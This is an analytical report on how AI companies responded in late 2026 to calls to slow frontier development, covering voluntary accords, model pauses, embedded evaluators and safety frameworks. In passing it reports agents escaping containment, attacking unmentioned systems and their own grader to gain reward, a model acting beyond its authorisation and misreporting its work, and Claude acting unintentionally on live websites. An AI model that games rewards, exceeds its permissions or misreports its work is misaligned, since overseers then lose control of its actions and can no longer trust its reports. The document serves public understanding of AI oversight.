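Sceptics also questioned the incident behind Amodei's second reason. Some observers told the Associated Press that people had disabled some of the guardrails in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Anthropic said it had deliberately run its models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards to test them, and that badly configured test environments had contributed to its three incidents, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. In the sceptics' view, engineers told a hacking system to hack, rewarded it for a high score and failed to contain it.

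Careless testing explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they attacked systems nobody had mentioned and then their own grader. Sceptics can answer that an agent trained to maximise a score will naturally attack whatever produces the score, so the people who set the task are at fault. But that answer describes misalignment, because developers asked for one thing, rewarded another and got an agent that pursued the reward. Such an agent can do enormous damage without malice or a wish for freedom.

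The sceptics are right that the incident doesn't show that AI has permanently escaped human control. People noticed the attack and ended it, and better-built test environments might have prevented it. Amodei's forecast requires agents that can survive that kind of response, and nobody has yet seen such agents.

Even so, a slower pace would help if the cause was carelessness. After its own incidents, Anthropic froze and overhauled parts of the system it uses to create training environments. It had found that it was struggling to check new environments as quickly as its staff made them.

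## What the companies did after calling for a slower pace

Seventeen days after publishing "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei signed a one-page agreement on AI safety at the White House. The agreement doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, and two of the other signers, Zuckerberg and Huang, opposed a slowdown. Some companies did slow down that autumn, but each did so on its own.

### The White House accord

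President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, and Brockman for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* named several people who attended but did not sign, including Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, two executives of the software company Palantir, and Nadella. It is surprising that Nadella did not sign, because Microsoft develops its own models and he had welcomed embedded evaluators about two weeks earlier.

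The signers promised four layers of "controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats get special mention.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
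3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and see that problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't binding in any other way and contains no penalties. The reports go to each company's own board, and the company doesn't have to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signers also didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. An auditor only has to check whether controls are "operating as intended", so a monitoring system designed to catch one attack in ten would pass if it caught one in ten.

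Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is harsh but mostly fair. In the accord's favour, its controls start during training, which matters because the models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased. Musk, who had made no commitment to outside evaluators when he endorsed Amodei's essay, had now made a weak one. The signers also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

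### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

OpenAI had already slowed down before the September calls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, the company cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

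OpenAI paused for a second time in September, after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Some work may have stopped for longer, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, training had only recently resumed.

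Pachocki had promised on 6 September that OpenAI would withhold further scaling "as needed". Within weeks it did, after another containment failure made a pause necessary. OpenAI later wrote that it had stopped "to undertake safety and security work", at "a real competitive cost". It did not mention the failure, so a reader who knew only that account would think the company had chosen when to pause.

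OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. The company had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

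Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explained that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. These traits are hard to separate, because an agent that has learned to get around obstacles may treat a missing permission as another one. The agents in July had behaved much like that.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision, because few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. That makes it less of a sacrifice, but OpenAI still gave up a scheduled launch during a close contest with Anthropic.

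Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had offered to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI also rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. The company had withheld an earlier version of Astra but released this one, despite these ratings, on the strength of its safeguards.

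The next day OpenAI explained its rules in "Managing frontier AI risk". It wrote that it would pause internal training or hold back a model whenever it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that this slowed its releases. It also reported tighter containment during training and broader monitoring of models in use.

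One of the new requirements is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

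This is more specific than Altman's 2023 promise to change plans if the balance of risks shifted. But OpenAI still decides whether the protections at each stage are "sufficient", and nobody outside the company can stop a model from advancing.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in September to give outsiders access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working inside the company, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz reviewed the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

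| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A narrower subject for each assessor |
| Access | Office space, company hardware, and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data, records and researchers; no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
| Closed to them | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Most of what lies outside the agreed subject |
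| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Terms vary; OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo |

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Without that right, a company could remove the most damaging evidence and leave a report that looked complete. Reuters reported days earlier that both companies had initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

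Excluding model architecture, the design of the network itself, is awkward because a new design might make a model's reasoning harder to read, which an evaluator would want to know before judging whether monitoring works. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because its evaluators may also work for competitors, but it says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter.

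METR is also the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside reviewers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic can block publication of its findings.

OpenAI's arrangement is weaker. A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR will study misaligned behaviour in one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

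Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can publish something they learn from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can report the refusal.

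The evaluators' access falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz found a bigger gap, since none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the evaluators' first job in the Amodei essay Altman was answering. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

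Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the announcement a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had promised. The three had a grievance, since OpenAI had accused them of improperly sharing information while working with outsiders, but the published terms independently support their complaint.

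### Anthropic holds back its next model

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations but kept releasing models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI defended such releases by saying they meant to moderate the pace, not stop.

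At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. Anthropic had also paused further frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement.

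Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were to follow, including some who had led work on capabilities. The article also says the company had found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. The fixes are reassuring, but the number suggests that security had been worryingly poor.

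Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. That distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses and makes it the clearest case of the pacing he had proposed. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can drop them without breaking a promise.

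### Two proposals on 30 November

OpenAI and Amodei both published proposals for the whole industry on 30 November. In "People must remain in control of the future", Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

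The first principle is the more unusual, because it would restrict even a perfectly aligned AI system. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" (quoted by NDTV Profit). In 2025 he had wanted developers to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he now thought that solving alignment might not be enough.

OpenAI wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, and it published its own models' scores over time as a start. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

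perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two rival companies' models each give the same passage a probability of 1/64. A model that splits the passage into three tokens has a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 64, while one that splits it into six shorter tokens has a perplexity of 2, the sixth root, even though it predicts the passage no better. To compare scores, companies would therefore have to agree on a test text and a common unit, such as characters.

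A harder problem is that perplexity mainly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better hacker without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI partly accounts for this by proposing to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity also doesn't show how far a model is ahead of people, so the first principle still needs its own measure.

Eight days earlier, Pachocki had argued that developers should commit to common limits, tied to perplexity, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass "a certain concrete milestone". He thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. But he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

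Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation instead, and proposed five principles for it:

- **Risk assessments.** Frontier companies would assess a model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.
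- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them employee-like access.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model could not help to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Regulators would block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power and left the thresholds to an agency.

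The power to block internal use and training fills a gap in his June essay, which covered only releases. The speed limit is also well designed, because it slows development most when self-improvement is fastest. Amodei compared it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company's next model would take twelve months to develop with existing tools, and a new model doubles the speed of research. If the company can use the new model immediately, it needs six months. With a three-month wait, it spends three months working at the old speed and four and a half on the remaining nine months' work, or seven and a half months in total. But if the new model makes research ten times as fast, the wait lengthens the project from 1.2 months to 3.9.

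Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. In the tenfold case, that would lengthen the project from 1.2 months to only about 1.6. Any version also has two loopholes. A company could make many small upgrades, none "much more capable" than the last, or describe capability research as safety work, since the two often overlap.

Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he didn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions are evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking it would usually want one federal law that overrides the states and shields anyone who obeys it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, still thought the plan would let incumbents write the rules. He also objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would have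 power over it. Amodei's June essay had asked for protections against political favouritism, but Le Pogam is right that a power to stop training is a much larger power to abuse.

Other critics thought he had asked for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman with a bill to ban superintelligence, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

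Amodei's plan is stronger than OpenAI's on enforcement, because a company that ignored the shared standard in OpenAI's plan would face no legal consequence. OpenAI's plan goes further on the limit itself. In its plan, OpenAI said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. In his, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Neither specified what evidence would be enough to make the company stop. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explained neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor how he would find out if he were wrong.

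### The race to the top, restated

Amodei also defended the strategy that had put Anthropic in the lead. In the race to the top, as he described it, Anthropic is meant to prove that a company can act responsibly, and competition then pushes its rivals to follow. He denied that the race is to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He gave hiring as an example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

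He then conceded a point critics had been making for years. The strategy works better for a company in the lead, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he added that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz stressed this point because it means Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep some of its influence. He also thought Anthropic was drawing others into two races at once, and that this wasn't worth it if even its best practices were inadequate.

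Embedded evaluators are a recent test of the race-to-the-top theory. Anthropic committed to them, Altman promised the same within hours, and the White House accord included outside assessment before the month ended. The commitment spread quickly, as the theory predicts, but OpenAI delivered a weaker version in November, and the accord's version was weaker still. Competitors copied the announcement more closely than the practice, as one would expect if recruits and customers notice announcements more easily than contract terms.

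### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Five days before the two proposals, Axios reported that AI leaders were arguing about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over that power, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, spoke in favor of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

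Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The views of some employees are weak evidence about company policy, and predicting that people will hand over power is different from wanting them to. Amodei's distinction is also reasonable, because a passenger in a self-driving car trusts a machine with their life without giving it any political power. But the distinction doesn't rule out a structural risk that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had described, in which people hand over decisions one at a time, each of which might look like trusting a self-driving car, until they can no longer take them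 back.

The dispute also made OpenAI's title, "People must remain in control of the future", part of its competition with Anthropic. Any company can agree with that sentiment, but Altman and Brockman's proposed limit on intelligence would be a real difference from Anthropic if OpenAI ever specified it numerically.

### Did AI progress slow down?

Publicly available models kept improving. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gave scores from the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September, scored about 57. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the September Astra's score at $1.01 per task instead of $6.24, so the cost of that level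 of ability fell by more than 80% in eleven weeks.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also reported that when it tested the models itself, the new Astra beat the old one by 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost.

These gains don't prove that the companies ignored their own advice. Much of the work behind a model released in November may predate September, and the effect of a delay in pretraining will not appear until 2027. A slowdown also means only that progress is slower than it would otherwise have been. An eight-point gain in eleven weeks might be a slowdown if the previous eleven weeks had brought twelve points, or an acceleration if they had brought four.

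The delays were short compared with what Amodei had asked for. In September he wanted an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and it would take almost nine six-week delays to add up to one year. A single delay also postpones the next model without changing how quickly the company improves its models afterwards. A pause in one stage of training may also free chips and researchers for other work on capabilities, in which case progress would slow by less than six weeks.

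To show that its pace had changed, a company would have to publish dated results on the same tests for its best internal models, from well before September to well after, along with how much computing power it spent on improving those models. OpenAI's perplexity history comes closest so far, and would be more useful if the company kept updating it and added measures of what models can do as agents. Evaluators could check such figures at Anthropic, whose progress METR reported in November was being sped up by AI.

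## Written safety policies and the share prospectus compared with the speeches

When METR reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic's safety framework already had a rule for that situation. In a safety framework, a company has to turn its leaders' warnings into instructions for its staff by naming a danger, explaining how it would recognise it, and setting out what happens next. An executive can write an essay about the end of humanity without giving staff any such instructions.

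### Five frameworks side by side

| Company and version | Catastrophes covered | Threshold for loss of control | What must happen when a model crosses a threshold | Who decides | If rivals lack safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | Yes, for AI that could carry out sabotage | Planned safeguards and a published risk analysis; a delay only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No promise to meet its own industry-wide standard alone |
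| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; hacking; AI self-improvement | No; related abilities are research topics | Safeguards before release ("High") and also during development ("Critical") | OpenAI's leaders, advised by staff | May adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated research; misalignment | Exploratory | Safeguards, and a safety case before release | Internal governance bodies | Its own adoption may depend on theirs |
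| Meta, 2026 | Biology and chemistry; hacking; loss of control | Yes | Development continues only with risks "within acceptable levels" | Meta's leaders; Zuckerberg has proposed a role for independent directors | Has dropped a test that counted only what its model would "uniquely enable" |
| xAI, June 2026 | Malicious use; loss of control | Tests for deception, but no numerical limit | Development continues only if xAI judges the risks acceptable | xAI | No fixed standard to relax |

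The frameworks are vaguest about loss of control, the danger behind many of the executives' gravest warnings. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Losing control of a superintelligence could easily meet all of these criteria except measurability. OpenAI lists several related abilities, such as self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests, as research categories without thresholds. It does have thresholds for AI self-improvement, which is one way control could be lost.

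Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, none of which covers people who use a model to hack. The first two cover models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and models that could help a well-funded team invent new ones. The other two cover misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and AI that automates research. Yet Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability persuaded Amodei to ask for new laws in June. Anthropic held Mythos back anyway, so the company can be more careful than its framework requires.

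Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, only if their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create.

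OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. If several companies had such a clause, each could cite the others' lower standards to justify lowering its own.

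### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy, fulfilling its March promise to set out checkable commitments. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Readers of "Core Views on AI Safety" had asked for this stopping condition.

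In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the details of its safety policy but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. It extended the testing interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

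Two smaller changes in 2025 made Anthropic's policy easier to comply with. In March, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the biological danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. Both arguments are plausible. In March, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and split its October 2024 threshold for AI research into two levels.

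In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument, in the policy itself, is that safety depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the company says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

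Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. It will then delay until its safeguards match theirs.

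Neither promise covers the situation Amodei usually describes, a close race in which some competitors are careless. The argument for continuing in such a race is serious, but Anthropic admitted in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It could have kept its earlier promise to stop and added an exception for that situation, much as OpenAI sets a requirement and reserves the right to adjust it. Anthropic's policy instead starts without a promise to stop and lists the cases in which the company would make one.

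Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and thought it left outsiders with little to rely on except trust. He also quoted the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thought that if Anthropic didn't meet the standard it recommends to others, at least while it was ahead, voluntary self-governance had largely failed.

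The new version improves some things. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. A change in April 2026 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and requires it to approve the reviewers. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic also wrote that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to do that, so the statement gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

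In September 2026, after Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic pointed to the policy in its defence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out "when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". That description fits the 2023 version, but the article gave no indication that seven months earlier Anthropic had removed its main promise to slow down.

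### What OpenAI rewrote

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also had a stopping rule. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of danger. After taking safeguards into account, it would release only models rated medium or below, and would continue developing only those rated high or below.

The April 2025 version has two thresholds and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The practical difference may be small, because OpenAI could count safeguards under the old rule too. But the old rule explicitly barred further development of some models, while the new one sets out what a dangerous model needs before work on it continues. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a "Critical" rating for hacking because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Under the 2023 rule, it would have had to argue that those safeguards reduced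 the remaining risk to medium.

OpenAI said its models were improving more often, without major new training runs, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, alongside slower expert investigations. It also wanted to focus on dangers that met clear criteria. It moved persuasion out of the framework and now handles it through other policies, including limits on political campaigning. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that AI's power to manipulate people was one of his greatest concerns. With persuasion outside the framework, none of the framework's thresholds can delay a model because of that risk.

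Both companies have paused or delayed work in 2026, so weaker written promises have not meant less restraint in practice. But when delays are voluntary, outsiders can't tell beforehand when a company should delay work, and nobody can show that it failed to do so.

### Grades from outside

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance, cover how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises its decisions.

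Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, and 47%, 39%, 54% and 75% in the four areas. Those four scores average 53.75%, so the areas appear to count equally towards the total.

One criterion is whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero, so the median was zero. Banks have had chief risk officers for decades, so an AI company could appoint one without a scientific breakthrough. This helps explain why the gap between the median and the best available practice is widest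 in governance, at 55 percentage points.

But a high score doesn't guarantee independence. By November 2026, Anthropic's officer was Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He may judge risk well, but he presumably also owns a lot of stock in the company he is supposed to restrain.

Stelling and colleagues found the companies weakest in the areas where their leaders' speeches are most alarming. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet thought of. For loss of control, they typically described open research directions instead of safeguards. They often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

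The researchers acknowledge that they graded documents rather than conduct, checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and had to use judgement in scoring. A careful company with a short document could therefore score lower than a careless one with a well-written document. Anthropic's score of 34% also predates the version of its policy that no longer includes a promise to pause.

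The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as documents. The institute collects evidence from public sources and a company questionnaire, and a small panel of independent experts gives letter grades in six areas. In the July 2025 edition, which used 33 indicators, Anthropic came top overall with a C+, but no company received better than a D for existential safety in that edition or the December one. The reviewers mainly complained that companies expected to build AGI within years but had no credible plan for keeping it under control.

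This is the most direct comparison available between what leaders fear and what their companies have prepared. A D partly reflects the state of the science, since nobody has a proven method for controlling a superintelligence. Letter grades from a few experts are also imprecise, and the panel can give more credit to companies that publish more. The institute isn't neutral either, since it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and one of its indicators is whether company staff have endorsed its statement calling for one.

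Frameworks now have some legal force in California. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it would address legal definitions of catastrophic risk, including California's, in separate compliance documents. Mowshowitz listed criticisms from Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its policy and has no binding provisions on using models internally.

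### A threshold put to the test

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best test so far of how a safety framework works when a danger approaches. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. It measures the normal rate in two ways, and progress must be twice as fast as both. One is the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, over at least three generations of models. The other is the rate it would expect now without significant help from AI.

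Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles the improvement made in a year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement (3 × 3). At double the rate, they make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). At 1.9 times the normal rate, the improvement is 9^1.9, or about 65-fold.

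Anthropic has struggled to assess this threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about the level of risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work.

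Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July. In July it specified that AI would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. This clarification is reasonable, because the threshold is supposed to detect runaway improvement. But Anthropic made these revisions while its models were approaching the threshold.

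In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Webull, it rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. It also raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

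METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

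The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's central estimate but left out its doubt about whether it had crossed its most important threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Amodei wrote in his September essay that recursive self-improvement had begun, which was closer to the private report than to the public one.

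METR had also independently investigated Anthropic's progress from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

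The speed-up was clearest in three models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, using only the earlier data. Outsiders who tracked only public models could reasonably have missed part of the speed-up.

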